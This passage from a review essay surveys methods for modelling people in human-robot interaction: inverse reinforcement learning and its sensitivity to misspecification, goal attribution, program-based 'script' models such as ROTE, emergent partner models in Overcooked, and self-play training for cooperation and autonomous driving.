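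The mirror image predicts the same behaviour, so a robot that only forecasts can ignore it. It matters more for judging manipulation. Armstrong and Mindermann propose that a machine overrides someone's preferences when it puts them in a situation where their behaviour scores badly by their own reward function. An advertising system might show a manipulative advert, record a purchase and conclude that the buyer wanted the product. An observer would need to know the buyer's reward function to apply the definition here, and the purchase is poor evidence of it.

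### Small errors in the model of people

Designers do make normative assumptions, and Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that slightly wrong ones can lead to large errors in the inferred reward. They measure the error by comparing how two reward functions rank all possible policies, on a scale from 0 for identical rankings to 1 for opposite ones. If the assumed discount rate or the assumed effects of actions are even slightly wrong, the error is not guaranteed to stay below 0.5.

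In the deposit example, suppose the observer assumes γ = 0.99, but the person's true discount rate is 0.98. The person receives 990 points on arriving, but the 1,000 they lose a step later counts as only 980. Each visit is therefore worth 10 points, or 10,000 if Φ = 1,000,000. Under the assumed rate, the behaviour gives no information about the size of Φ, so the observer may settle on a reward function that fits the data perfectly but mostly rewards visiting one place.

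Small errors in measuring the behaviour can be just as damaging. Someone who picks the left-hand door 50.1% of the time seems to prefer it slightly, and someone who picks it 49.9% of the time seems to prefer the right-hand one, but no realistic number of observations would distinguish the two rates. Misjudging β does no harm by this measure as long as its sign is right, because the error scales all rewards by the same factor.

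Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They also prove a worst case, in which a person's behaviour is almost exactly as assumed but the inferred reward is badly wrong. To construct it, they had to make the person biased towards precisely the actions that happened to be in the data, which is unlikely in practice. Under a further condition, they prove that

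E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · E[ KL(π* ‖ π̃) ]

where θ* is the true set of reward weights, θ̃ is the estimate, π* is the person's actual behaviour and π̃ is the behaviour that the model assumes. Halving the error in the model of the person then halves the limit on the squared error in the weights. The condition, *strong log-concavity*, means roughly that each action's likelihood has a single peak as the weights vary, and c measures how sharp the peak is. It rules out, for example, a person who already prefers chocolate to vanilla but would switch to vanilla if chocolate became even more rewarding to them. The condition seems natural, but the researchers found a simple navigation problem that violates it.

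They then tested the idea on *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. Ten people played, often crashing because they misjudged gravity, and the researchers used behaviour cloning to model how they played. The observer had to infer the pad's position from this behaviour. It first assumed nearly perfect play, and the researchers gradually mixed the cloned human play into that assumption. The closer the assumption came to the real behaviour, the better its estimate became, with no sudden failures.

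Skalse and Abate object that the bound measures distance between weights, which can mislead because two reward functions with very small weights are close together even if one is the negative of the other. They add that the proof assumes a single best-fitting reward, which real problems rarely have. The experiments are also easier than most real tasks, because the observer had to estimate only one number and its model of people improved in a straight line towards the truth.

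The two sets of results are compatible. Inference can go badly wrong if the reward function could be almost anything, but it can be quite stable if the designer has narrowed it down to a few plausible weights. Narrowing helps only if the true reward is among the remaining candidates. In the study of lane changes on German motorways, the true reward apparently wasn't among them, and the fitted models often drove into other cars.

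### What further assumptions can achieve

Predicting what a person will do does not require knowing their true reward, so a robot can predict whether Alice will call without knowing why she would. Skalse and Abate's *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes two uses of the method. A reward inferred in order to imitate someone only has to help the imitation, but a system meant to learn what people want needs the right reward.

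This reply works less well in new situations, where rewards that fit the old data equally well may lead to different predictions, as with the two bins. Yet new situations are the main reason to infer preferences. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars so heavily, and with so little variation, that researchers can't tell from past sales how buyers would respond to a lower tax. Gillingham and colleagues therefore estimated car owners' preferences and calculated what would happen if the country cut this tax and raised the one on fuel. In their model, most citizens are better off, tax revenue rises and carbon emissions fall. Like the forecast for a six-second wait at the doorway, this calculation depends on preferences staying the same.

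Designers can reduce the disagreement by collecting more varied data, for example by watching the worker with the bins in several positions. They can also add modest assumptions about how well people choose. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, do not specify how people make mistakes. They only set a limit, ε_k, on how far each person k falls short of the best possible result, and keep every reward function r for which

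(best possible total under r) − (person k's total under r) ≤ ε_k

holds for everyone observed. Each new person can remove candidates but never add any. If a courier's route is at most slightly worse than the best one, for instance, then the courier isn't trying to arrive as late as possible. That rules out the mirror image without a detailed theory of the courier's mistakes.

Kim and colleagues also prove that none of the people has to act nearly optimally, provided that their behaviour covers enough different situations. However, the method never rules out a reward function that scores everything equally, so it needs an extra rule to avoid choosing one. The limits ε_k also have to be true and are not derived from the behaviour, so they are normative assumptions too. The researchers tested the method on grid worlds and on training a language model, but not on people working with robots.

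A more ambitious reply is to model the biases themselves. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, start from the fact that drivers can't pay attention to everything. In their model, a driver first selects a set of objects C to think about, with probability

P(C) ∝ exp( V(C) − |C| + H(C) )

V(C) is how well the driver would actually do by planning as if only the objects in C existed, |C| is the number of those objects, and H(C) is a bias towards noticing or ignoring certain kinds of object. The driver then makes the best plan for this simplified scene.

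In a small simulated world, reaching the goal earns 100 points, hitting a parked car loses 100, and driving over ice makes the car slip sideways 40% of the time. The best policy avoids both ice patches. A driver with a moderate bias against noticing ice crosses one patch, and a driver with a strong bias crosses both and risks sliding into the parked cars. An observer who assumed that the second driver had noticed the ice might conclude that this driver doesn't mind crashing.

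The researchers simulated 1,000 drivers with different biases and tried to recover the biases from 125 journeys per driver. They recovered the bias about traffic cones more accurately than the one about parked cars. Hitting a parked car is so serious that drivers attend to parked cars almost regardless of their bias, which makes that bias hard to infer from their behaviour. The researchers also applied the method to simulated drivers in scenes from Waymo's recordings.

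These results show that attention can be part of a goal-based model, but they don't answer Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, because the observer knew the drivers' rewards and estimated only their biases. Learning both is much harder. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) tried to learn both from behaviour on similar tasks and, according to Hong and colleagues, concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge.

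A person's bias can even help an observer who knows what it is. Hong and colleagues cite a study by Chan and others in which people with a known kind of irrationality revealed more about their rewards than perfectly rational people would. At the doorway, someone who always yields shows only that they prefer yielding, but someone who yields 70% of the time also shows how strong the preference is, if the observer knows β. When no known bias fits, a robot can at least lower its confidence in the goal model.

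### When a goal is the better description

Dennett instead asks when it is useful to attribute goals to a system. On his *physical stance*, an observer predicts a system from its construction and the laws of physics. On his *intentional stance*, the observer treats it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and predicts that it will act on them. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, discuss some of Dennett's examples. Someone who thinks that a falling stone wants to reach the ground still has to explain why it follows a parabola, so physics is simpler. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heats when it is cold" and "tries to keep the room warm" are about equally simple. A neural network that plays Go is easier to describe as trying to win, because a mechanical description is a huge list of numbers.

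Orseau and colleagues turned this choice into a calculation. Their *device* maps situations directly to actions, which makes it closer to a black-box model than to physics. Their *agent* usually picks the best action for some goal. If both descriptions start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

where each M is the probability that the description assigns to the observed actions.

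Suppose there are four possible actions and four possible goals, and someone takes ten steps that are all optimal for one goal. Assume also that every step has only one best action, and that the other three goals fit too poorly to matter. The agent description allows for an unknown error rate ε and averages over all its values from 0 to 1, so the probability of ten best actions in a row is

∫₀¹ (1 − ε)¹⁰ dε = 1/11

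The observer doesn't know the goal in advance, so M_agent is 1/4 × 1/11 = 1/44.

The device description depends on the *context*, which in their experiments is what the system is facing and which action it took last. The observer starts with no idea which action belongs to which context. If a context occurs n times, always with the same action, its probability is

3! · n! / (n + 3)!

This is 1/286 for n = 10 and 1/10 for n = 2. With five contexts that occur twice each, M_device is therefore (1/10)⁵.

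| | All ten steps in one context | Two steps in each of five contexts |
|---|---|---|
| M_agent | 1/44 | 1/44 |
| M_device | 1/286 | 1/100,000 |
| P(agent) | 0.867 | 0.9996 |

Varied contexts favour the agent description because the device description has to be fitted to each context from scratch. Suppose the person has taken eight steps and now enters the fifth context. The device description gives each of the four actions a probability of 1/4. The agent description uses the goal inferred from the first eight steps and gives the best action for that goal a probability of 9/10.

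The 0.867 would drop to 0.21 if the observer had to consider 100 possible goals instead of four, whereas the figure for five contexts would still be 0.99. Ten identical actions in the same context are therefore weak evidence of a purpose.

Orseau and colleagues tried the test on a triangle that moved around a grid with four coloured balloons as possible goals. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the test favoured the device description by more than 200 million to one. When it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, the test still favoured the agent description, by almost 100,000 to one. A triangle that turned whenever it met a wall was classed as a device. Someone might describe it as wanting to avoid walls, but avoiding walls was not on the list of possible goals.

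Besides the list of goals, the comparison depends on whether the model allows the goal to change. In another trial, the triangle headed for one balloon and then changed course for another. The agent description fitted this path far better than the device description when it allowed for a change of goal, but worse when it assumed one fixed goal. People often change their minds, so a black box might beat a goal-based model only because that model assumed a fixed goal.

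### Both descriptions at once

Orseau and colleagues treat the two descriptions as competitors. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, treat them as two kinds of explanation for the same behaviour that can both be valid. They ask only whether a system behaves *as if* it had a goal, not whether it is "really" an agent. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) similarly argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because goals depend on who is explaining the behaviour.

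In the formal version by McGregor and colleagues, an observer attributes to a system a goal and beliefs about its surroundings. The attribution is valid if, given those beliefs, the system's behaviour offers the best possible chance of reaching the goal. By this standard, every system has at least one valid goal, though it may be trivial, such as an outcome that happens whatever the system does.

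Their companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), proves that a policy is the only best one for some goal exactly when it involves no randomness. A person who yields 70% of the time therefore can't be following the only best policy for any goal. Except in some cases where memory is limited, mixing two actions is optimal only if both are equally good, and then any other mixture is just as good. A goal alone therefore can't predict the 70%, so the model also needs a source of variation. Noisy rationality adds this variation through β. Rawat and Rust explain that economists usually attribute it to circumstances that the person can observe but the researcher can't.

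The companion paper also questions whether behaviour can separate agents from non-agents, even in principle. This challenges the agents-and-devices test less than it seems to, because Orseau and colleagues call their probability subjective and accept that it depends on what the observer already knows. The test can still help a designer find out which of two models better predicts a given set of recordings.

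On the as-if view, a designer can describe the same person by a yield rate at the doorway and by a destination in the corridor without contradiction. Any valid goal that gives good forecasts is enough for prediction. A robot that acts on someone's behalf needs more, because both of Alice's goals are valid by this standard but require opposite kinds of help.

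## Is there a middle way between reflexes and goals?

A pedestrian who reaches a crossing waits for the green light and then walks. A robot can use this rule to predict what the pedestrian will do, without needing their destination or thousands of recordings of the junction. Psychologists and computer scientists call such a routine a *script*. It links conditions to actions, often with some memory of what has already happened. A script has more structure than a yield rate at a doorway, but it need not include the person's goal.

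People often see each other this way. In *The Detection of Automatic Behavior in Other People*, Ullman and Bass (2024) give the example of a coffee-shop employee who asks whether a customer wants milk. The customer rarely wonders which beliefs and desires led to the question, and Ullman and Bass argue that there are none to find. In their survey of people in the United States, participants reported that a significant share of their interactions over the past week involved someone acting automatically. In a second study, participants watched short video clips and quickly agreed on who was acting automatically. The two studies, with 4,528 participants in total, measure how people perceive others. Ullman and Bass acknowledge that the survey can't establish how often those others really were following a script.

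### From recorded actions to a program

*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned this idea into a prediction method called ROTE (Representing Others' Trajectories as Executables). ROTE gives a large language model a short record of what someone did and what was around them at each step, and prompts it to write a concise Python program that would have produced the same actions. In the main tests, ROTE collected 30 such programs.

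The prompt tells the language model to assume that the person is a *finite state machine*, a system that moves between a few internal states according to fixed rules. A night watchman, for example, might have one state for walking along a wall and another for crossing the yard. These states distinguish a script from a reflex, because the same surroundings can lead to different actions depending on what the person was doing before.

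ROTE then uses Bayes' rule to weight the programs:

P(λ | h) ∝ P(λ) · Π_t P(a_t | o_t, λ)

Here λ is a program, h is the record, and o_t and a_t are the situation and the person's action at step t. Each program is supposed to return one action for each situation. ROTE gives that action a probability of 1 − ε and divides the error rate ε equally among the other actions. Without ε, a single slip by the person would rule out an otherwise good program.

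ROTE calculates a program's starting weight, P(λ), by multiplying the probabilities that the language model assigns to each token (a word or part of a word) as it writes the program. None of these probabilities is above 1, so longer programs tend to start with less weight, although there is no separate penalty for length. The language model has already seen the person's actions when it assigns these probabilities, so P(λ) is not a true prior. Those actions count as evidence twice, which can make ROTE too confident.

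ROTE predicts the next action by running the programs in the current situation and taking a weighted vote of their outputs. It also uses the language model to replace programs that reproduce none of the recorded actions.

### A cleaner in a corridor

In an invented example, a robot shares a corridor with a cleaner, who can walk on, turn back, move left, move right or empty a bin. The language model has written two programs:

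- Program A: walk on until there is a wall, then turn back.
- Program B: do the same, but empty any bin on the way.

Program B is 21 tokens longer. If each extra token has a probability of 95% and the programs are otherwise equally likely, B starts out about a third as probable as A (0.95²¹ ≈ 0.34). With ε = 0.1, the action a program predicts has probability 0.9, and each of the other four has probability 0.025. The cleaner walks on for three steps, reaches a bin and empties it.

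| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weight | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Probability of walking on three times | 0.729 | 0.729 |
| Probability of then emptying the bin | 0.025 | 0.9 |
| Product of the three | 0.014 | 0.164 |
| New weight | 0.08 | 0.92 |

The first three steps don't change the odds, because both programs predicted them. The bin multiplies the odds in favour of B by 36. At the next bin, the robot assigns 83% probability to the cleaner emptying it and 9% to the cleaner walking on.

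If the cleaner walks past that bin, the weights return to 0.75 and 0.25. Perhaps the cleaner only empties full bins, but neither program includes that condition. Bayes' rule can only reweight the existing programs, so the robot depends on the language model to generate a better one.

### Tests in a grid and a simulated home

Jha and colleagues first tested ROTE in *Construction*, a small grid world where agents walk around walls and carry coloured blocks. They wrote ten scripts, such as patrolling the edge or collecting blue blocks, and recorded simulated agents following them. Ten people then acted out their own interpretations of the same scripts. The final test used *Partnr*, a simulator of homes and offices, where agents controlled by language models did chores. The task was to predict which of 19 tools, such as those for exploring or picking something up, the agent would use next.

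One rival method asked a language model for the next action. Another, AutoToM, inferred the agent's goals. It used a language model to suggest what the agent might believe and want, and Bayesian inference to find the most likely action. The table shows the share of correct predictions in each method's best result across three small language models. The grid figures cover about ten future actions, and the home figures cover one.

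| Method | Scripted agents in the grid | People in the grid | Agents in the home |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROTE | 52% | 33% | 54% |
| Asking a language model directly | 34% | 18% | 33% |
| Goal inference (AutoToM) | 20% | 16% | 5% |
| Guessing at random | 17% | 17% | 5% |

ROTE was clearly the best of these methods, though its best result could be picked from four versions. The comparison is weaker evidence about goal inference in general, because AutoToM did little better than random guessing. AutoToM scored zero in every test with two of the three language models, so it may have failed to produce usable answers with them. A goal-inference method built for this grid, or one with a stronger language model, might have done much better.

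ROTE also significantly outperformed behaviour cloning in all three tests. The grid result is impressive because the behaviour cloning network had trained on many recordings of the same ten scripts, while ROTE saw only the first 20 or so steps of the run it had to predict. But the network had to work from images, whereas ROTE's programs received the exact positions of walls and blocks, so some of the gap may reflect the input rather than the value of scripts.

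Twenty-five people also tried to predict what the human players would do next. Jha and colleagues report that ROTE matched these predictors' accuracy on average. ROTE was better at predicting repetitive tasks, such as moving up if possible and otherwise down. The people were much better at predicting a clockwise patrol and tasks with an obvious purpose, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner.

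The human players had also received scripts to act out, so the study shows that a program can capture people's scripted behaviour, even though they add their own interpretations and mistakes. It doesn't show how much of ordinary life is scripted enough for this to work.

Scripts have two practical advantages over the rival methods. First, they can keep making predictions without another call to the language model, so ROTE is very fast at long sequences, although its first prediction is slow. Second, they can be used in new environments. After watching an agent for 20 steps in one grid, ROTE predicted its behaviour in a different grid without updating the weights. It was less accurate than in the original grid but still better than the other methods. Behaviour cloning has trouble with such changes because of covariate shift, whereas a rule such as "turn at the wall" works wherever there are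 walls.

The researchers also tried forcing the programs into a strict state-machine format. This made little difference in the grid. In the home, accuracy fell from 54% to 44% with one language model, and Jha and colleagues suggest that goal inference might suit such settings better. But accuracy rose from 44% to 51% with another language model, and the margins of error were wide, so it is unclear from these results when strict scripts stop working.

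### Does "bring toys to chairs" contain a goal?

In the main illustration of ROTE, a robot picks up a toy. At that point, ROTE's prediction is split between the robot tidying the toys in the bedroom and putting them on chairs in the living room. Once the robot puts the toy on a chair, ROTE gives most of the weight to a script called "bringing toys to chairs". That sounds very much like a goal, and Jha and colleagues use the word "goal" when they describe the example.

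Whether a script is a middle way between reflexes and goals depends on its code. One script might be "pick up a toy, take six steps forward and put it down". Another with the same name might be "pick up a toy, find the nearest chair, plan the shortest route and put the toy on it". If someone moves the chair into the hall, the first script predicts that the toy will end up on the floor, while the second predicts that the person will walk to the hall. The second script is really a goal-based model, because it contains a target and a way of planning towards it.

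Several of the ten test scripts are of the second kind. For example, the agent that collects blue blocks uses A*, a standard search method, to find the shortest path to the next block. One patrolling agent counts a penalty for touching coloured blocks, which amounts to a small reward function.

Orseau and colleagues anticipated this problem. Their test compares "devices", which react, with "agents", which pursue goals. If a device can be any computer program, it can include a planner and a goal. Describing an agent as a device is then longer than describing it as an agent by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of the planner. ROTE's programs are written in Python, which can express any computation, so they can include goals too.

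The sample programs that Jha and colleagues publish contain less of a goal than the toy example suggests. One program for the grid has the agent interact with a block if it is standing on one with empty hands, and otherwise move randomly while avoiding walls and other agents. One for the home predicts that the agent will use the exploration tool whenever it is available. Goals can enter earlier, though. In some versions of ROTE, the language model first summarises the recording in words, and the published summaries begin with the agent's "overall goal or strategy".

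Another approach is to examine the program's behaviour instead of its code. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) proposes a measure based on how well a given goal predicts a policy. For each score a policy could achieve on the goal, the prediction is the most random policy with that score. A program that reliably puts toys on chairs should therefore rate as strongly directed at that outcome, even if the word "chair" appears nowhere in its code. But a program that reliably keeps toys off chairs can rate just as highly for the same goal, because the measure doesn't distinguish pursuing an outcome from avoiding it.

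The philosopher Emma Borg raises a deeper doubt about whether behaviour alone is enough for prediction. In *On Deflationary Accounts of Human Action Understanding* (2018), she describes Jill, who is wearing running clothes, out of breath and filling a glass from the tap. An observer might infer that Jill is thirsty and so will drink, or might predict this directly from the scene, without inferring thirst. Borg accepts that people do both, but argues that direct prediction works only against a background of attributing mental states. If Jill were standing beside a wilting plant, for instance, the same movements might lead to a different prediction, and it is hard to explain why without mentioning what she might want.

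Borg's argument concerns how people understand each other, so it doesn't prove that a machine needs goals. But it suggests one reason ROTE can work from so few observations. The language model learned from text in which people constantly explain actions by what someone wants, and this may help it pick out toys and chairs as relevant rather than the colour of the carpet.

Even a script with a target contains less information than a reward function. "Bring toys to chairs" doesn't specify whether the person would use the sofa if every chair were full. It also doesn't specify how much the person cares, so a robot can't use it to decide whether clearing a chair for them is worth getting in their way.

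### Partner models that nobody built in

Engineers can read a program to look for a goal, but a neural network is harder to inspect, and it may learn something about its partner without being explicitly trained to. Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, looked for this in a model-free learner that played *Overcooked*. It was rewarded only for cooking, mainly for delivering soup, and nothing in its design or training explicitly required it to model its partner.

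The partners were also programs. Each could prepare ingredients and serve soup, but had to wait between actions for a number of steps that depended on the job and the partner. The learner couldn't observe these waits directly, but it could choose its partner's job at every step. Its network was *recurrent*, meaning that it carried a memory from one step to the next, in this case a list of 128 numbers.

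To find out what the memory contained, the researchers used *linear probes*. A probe computes a score for each possible speed k:

score_k = w_k · m + b_k

where m is the memory, averaged over the game so far, and w_k and b_k are numbers fitted to examples. The speed with the highest score is the probe's answer. The researchers fitted the probes on 16 of every 20 games with each partner and tested them on the other four. A probe this simple can do little reasoning of its own, so if it succeeds, the information must already be in the memory in a fairly direct form.

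At the start of a game, the probes did no better than probes fitted to random numbers. They became more accurate as the learner spent time with its partner, so the memory was picking up information about the partner's speed. They did best with learners that had trained with many partners and could assign the jobs. They did much worse with learners that had trained with just as many partners but couldn't assign jobs, and had less use for information about a partner's speeds.

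The probes also worked to some extent on learners that had trained with only one partner, and worked better on them than on the learners that couldn't assign jobs. This is surprising, because a learner with a single partner has no reason to distinguish fast partners from slow ones. It is probably because a partner's speed affects everything that happens in the kitchen, so almost any memory of recent events contains some information about it. A successful probe therefore shows that the information is present in the learner's memory, but not that the learner uses it.

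The learner's behaviour is better evidence that it uses its memory. After training with many partners, it tended to give new partners the job they were faster at. In another experiment, the researchers replaced the partner halfway through a game with one with the opposite strengths. Soup production fell and then recovered as the learner moved the new partner to the other job. The learner's memory also came to resemble its memory from games played entirely with that kind of partner.

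This still doesn't prove that the stored speeds caused the change in assignments. A more direct test would be to change those speeds in the memory and check whether the learner assigns different jobs. Mon-Williams and colleagues suggest a related future experiment in which a game starts with the memory from an earlier one.

Seeing the partner was not essential. In one version of the game, learners received information only about their own square, direction and held object, while their partner prepared ingredients with varying reliability. Learners trained with a range of partners delivered 9.43 soups per game on average, compared with 5.8 for those trained with one partner and 1.08 for those without memory. The first group could apparently tell how reliable a partner was from the effects on their own work.

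### Why partner models often fail to appear

The kitchen experiment used quite specific conditions. When the researchers made the learner faster, it needed its partner less and settled on a policy that ignored the partner's abilities.

*Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2025) studies multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), in which several agents learn together. It shows that a group can succeed without modelling anyone, even in a game that seems to require it. Four learners each chose an action and predicted the others' actions, and the whole group earned points for correct predictions. Learners that received no observations scored about 9, compared with almost 10 for learners that had a memory and could see their neighbours' previous actions. The learners without observations had settled on a convention, much as drivers who always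 keep right don't need to study each oncoming car.

When the researchers replaced two of the four learners with programs that followed their own fixed rules, scores fell to between 4 and 5. They then trained new learners alongside two programs that repeated cycles of actions from a random starting point. No convention could work with these partners. Learners with a memory learned to recognise and predict the cycles, while those without observations failed. The same kind of network could therefore model its partners or ignore them, depending on whether ignoring them was good enough.

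A robot trained with a partner that learns alongside it may rely on a private convention that no human shares. High scores alone can't reveal the problem. Tessera and colleagues found that networks without memory did almost as well as recurrent ones at a two-player version of *Hanabi*, a card game that researchers often use to test theory of mind.

### Skill or goals?

The *Overcooked* learners represented their partners' skill. The probes recovered how fast a partner could do each job, and the learner itself chose which job the partner did. No partner wanted a different soup or preferred one job to the other, so there were no differences in goals for the network to learn. The experiment shows that model-free learning can produce a partner model, but it does not show whether it would produce a model of what the partner wants.

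The learner's memory would probably come to reflect its partner's goals if those goals affected the reward. Suppose some partners made only onion soup and others only tomato, and the learner had to fetch the right ingredients. A memory that reflected the partner's choice of soup would then be as useful as one that reflected speed. The same should apply to black-box predictors trained on recordings of people. If drivers who want the next exit move differently from those who don't, a network that predicts both groups well has probably learned something that corresponds to wanting the exit.

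Even then, researchers could disagree about what the network had learned. Borg describes a similar dispute about chimpanzees. A low-ranking chimpanzee tends to go for hidden food if a dominant one did not see where it was hidden. The low-ranking chimpanzee may be reasoning about what the dominant one saw, or only registering whether the dominant one had a clear line of sight to the food. Similarly, a network's apparent representation of "this driver wants the exit" might only be a record of speed, lane position and recent glances in the mirror that happens to predict an exit well.

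Designers don't build goals into a black-box model, but it may learn to encode them during training.

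## Do more lifelike models of people train better robots?

A robot that learns by trial and error needs far more encounters than people can supply, so engineers often let it practise with simulated people. A black-box model can serve as a simulated person if the simulation carries out the actions the model predicts. Early research on a cooking game seemed to support the natural assumption that a robot learns more from simulated people the more they behave like real ones, but later results are less clear.

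### Practising with a copy of oneself

The easiest practice partners to obtain are copies of the learner, because they require no human data. In *self-play*, the learner practises with these copies, which improve as it does. Self-play produced programs that beat human experts at Go and other competitive games. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) argued that this success would not carry over to cooperation. If one player wins what the other loses, an opponent's unexpected mistake can only help. In a cooperative game, a player who relies on a partner to make the best move may end up with the worst possible result when the partner doesn't.

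Self-play can also produce private conventions like those Tessera and colleagues found. For example, programs trained together on *Hanabi* learned to hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable, a convention no human partner would immediately understand.

To test their argument, Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of *Overcooked* that has since become a standard test of coordination. It has five kitchens, including one so cramped that players collide, a ring they can circle in either direction, and one where neither player can finish a soup alone.

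The researchers recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen, split the games in half, and used behaviour cloning to make a simulated player from each half. One clone served as a practice partner and the other stood in for people during tests. Self-play agents and agents from a population of learners that had trained together both did far worse with the stand-in than with their own copies. Agents that had trained with the practice partner did much better with the stand-in.

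Sixty people then played with one type of agent each. Agents trained with the clone scored highest in three kitchens and did about as well as the best alternative in the other two. The overall advantage was significant but smaller than in simulation, perhaps because people learned to work around their partner's habits, which the clone could not do. One self-play agent used only the top pot and waited beside it while the person filled the bottom one. In the ring, self-play agents kept bumping into people until the people gave way.

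These results seem to favour lifelike partners, but the clone was not very lifelike. It sometimes walked into the other player repeatedly, so the researchers made it move at random when stuck. They also considered whether the clone helped because it behaved more erratically than a self-play agent and so exposed the learner to more situations. In that case, its resemblance to a person might not matter. They thought this unlikely, but suggested that self-play might work better if a single agent had to learn many different kitchens.

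### Variety instead of likeness

In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) replaced the clone with a varied set of artificial partners, a method they call Fictitious Co-Play. They trained 32 self-play agents from different random starting points and saved three versions of each: untrained, about half as good as the final version, and fully trained. A new agent then practised with all 96 versions. These no longer learned, so the new agent had to adapt to them. The different starting points produced different conventions, such as which way to walk round the ring, and the three versions provided different levels of skill.

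In the study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with a mixture of agents. Teams with the new agent delivered significantly more soup than teams with an agent trained by self-play, one trained in a population that learned together, or one trained with a human clone. People also preferred the new agent to all three, though the preference over the clone-trained agent was only just statistically significant.

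Training with weak partners more than doubled the new agent's score. In tests with a stand-in trained to imitate people, its teams delivered an average of 10.6 soups per game, compared with 4.7 when the untrained and half-trained partners were left out of training. The number of starting points mattered less. Four gave 8.4 soups, and 128 gave only slightly more than 32. An untrained network doesn't play like a person in any detail, but the people in the study often stood still, which a fully trained agent's usual partners rarely do.

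The comparison with cloning may be somewhat unfair, because Strouse and colleagues recorded only five human games per kitchen and used half of this data for the practice partner. A clone built from more data might have trained a better agent.

More recent work further supports the explanation that Carroll and colleagues had doubted. In *OvercookedV2* (2025), Gessler, Ellis and colleagues expanded an agent's training to include situations that an unfamiliar partner might create. They found that failures with new partners in the original game came largely from unfamiliar situations, and concluded that the game was unsuitable for testing deeper coordination. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) describes essentially the experiment that Carroll and colleagues had suggested. Agents trained by self-play across many environments could cooperate with new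 partners, including people, in environments they had never seen. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), practice with a range of deliberately imperfect partners also carried over to games with 40 human participants.

However, variety has limits. Gessler and colleagues built a new version of the game in which covering every situation isn't enough, because some tasks require the players to work out a shared signal as they play.

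An agent can also miss differences in what people want. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where tomato soup takes many extra moves, so every partner trained to maximise the score makes onion soup. A person who dislikes onions may cook with tomatoes, and an agent trained by Fictitious Co-Play then spoils the soup. A learner can pick up differences between its partners without being told about them, as Mon-Williams and colleagues found with speed, but only if its practice partners differ in the relevant way. Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that their method may produce poor partners when the reward function doesn't match how people approach the task.

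### Cars that practise with other simulated cars

Self-play has since spread to driving, where one policy typically controls every car in a simulation. A 2025 system called Gigaflow reportedly drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents in which a car crashed or left the road. Its designers created variety by giving cars different reward weights. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) uses the same technique, so some of its simulated drivers put avoiding collisions above everything else and others give it almost no weight.

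The system in *TerraZero* (2026) learned through self-play, without any human demonstrations, and came top in two planning benchmarks, one of which consists of rare, interactive situations. It also learned to drive on the left without explicit instruction. *SHRED* (2026) extends the approach to pedestrians and cyclists, who have their own goals, rewards and ways of moving. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports that driving skills learned this way carried over to real-world sensor data after light adaptation. But in *DriveZero* (2026), self-play had no consistent advantage over training among a simpler mixture of recorded and rule-based cars.

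Human knowledge still enters these systems through the reward function, and gaps in it affect how the cars drive. Sisask and colleagues trained cars on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to use them. The cars lost points for crossing a red stop line, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction, so some cars drove round it in the oncoming lane. The reward had no term for stop signs, and the cars usually stopped at them only when another vehicle was coming. Sometimes a car pulled out to overtake and met a rule-based car head-on, and both braked but neither moved out of the way.

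Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, measured how much human data self-play needs. Their cars gained a point for reaching their destination and lost one for colliding or leaving the road. With nothing else to guide them, the cars drove very fast and squeezed through narrow gaps. The researchers then cloned a driver from 30 minutes of recordings and trained new cars to minimise

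(self-play loss) + λ · KL( clone ‖ car's policy )

The second term penalises the car when its action probabilities differ from the clone's in the situations the car reaches. This discourages driving styles no human would use. The clone serves here as a reference for the car's behaviour, rather than as a forecaster or practice partner. *SPACeR* (2025) has a similar design but uses a much larger human model as the reference.

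| Policy | Human driving data | At-fault collisions among replayed traffic | Realism of the car's own driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | None | 2.1% | 0.680 |
| Self-play with an anchor | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 0.725 |
| SMART, trained to imitate people | 52 days | 1.6% | 0.755 |

The anchor made the cars safer and more human-like, and extending the recordings to 30 hours added little. But the most realistic policy was not the safest. This comparison is about the realism of the robot car itself, not of its practice partners, and the replayed traffic could not react to the car. Cornelisse and colleagues say it is an open question how well such results carry over to real roads.

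### A direct test on a motorway and in a handover

In October 2026, Jiang, Kulic and colleagues at Monash University in Australia tested the assumption that more realistic models of people train better robots. In *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, they built 14 models of people, scored their realism, and compared the robots trained with each one.

Eight of the models were drivers, mostly based on drone recordings of German motorways. Three of these were rule-based. One, the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), sets a car's acceleration to

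a · [ 1 − (v/v_max)⁴ − (d*/d)² ]

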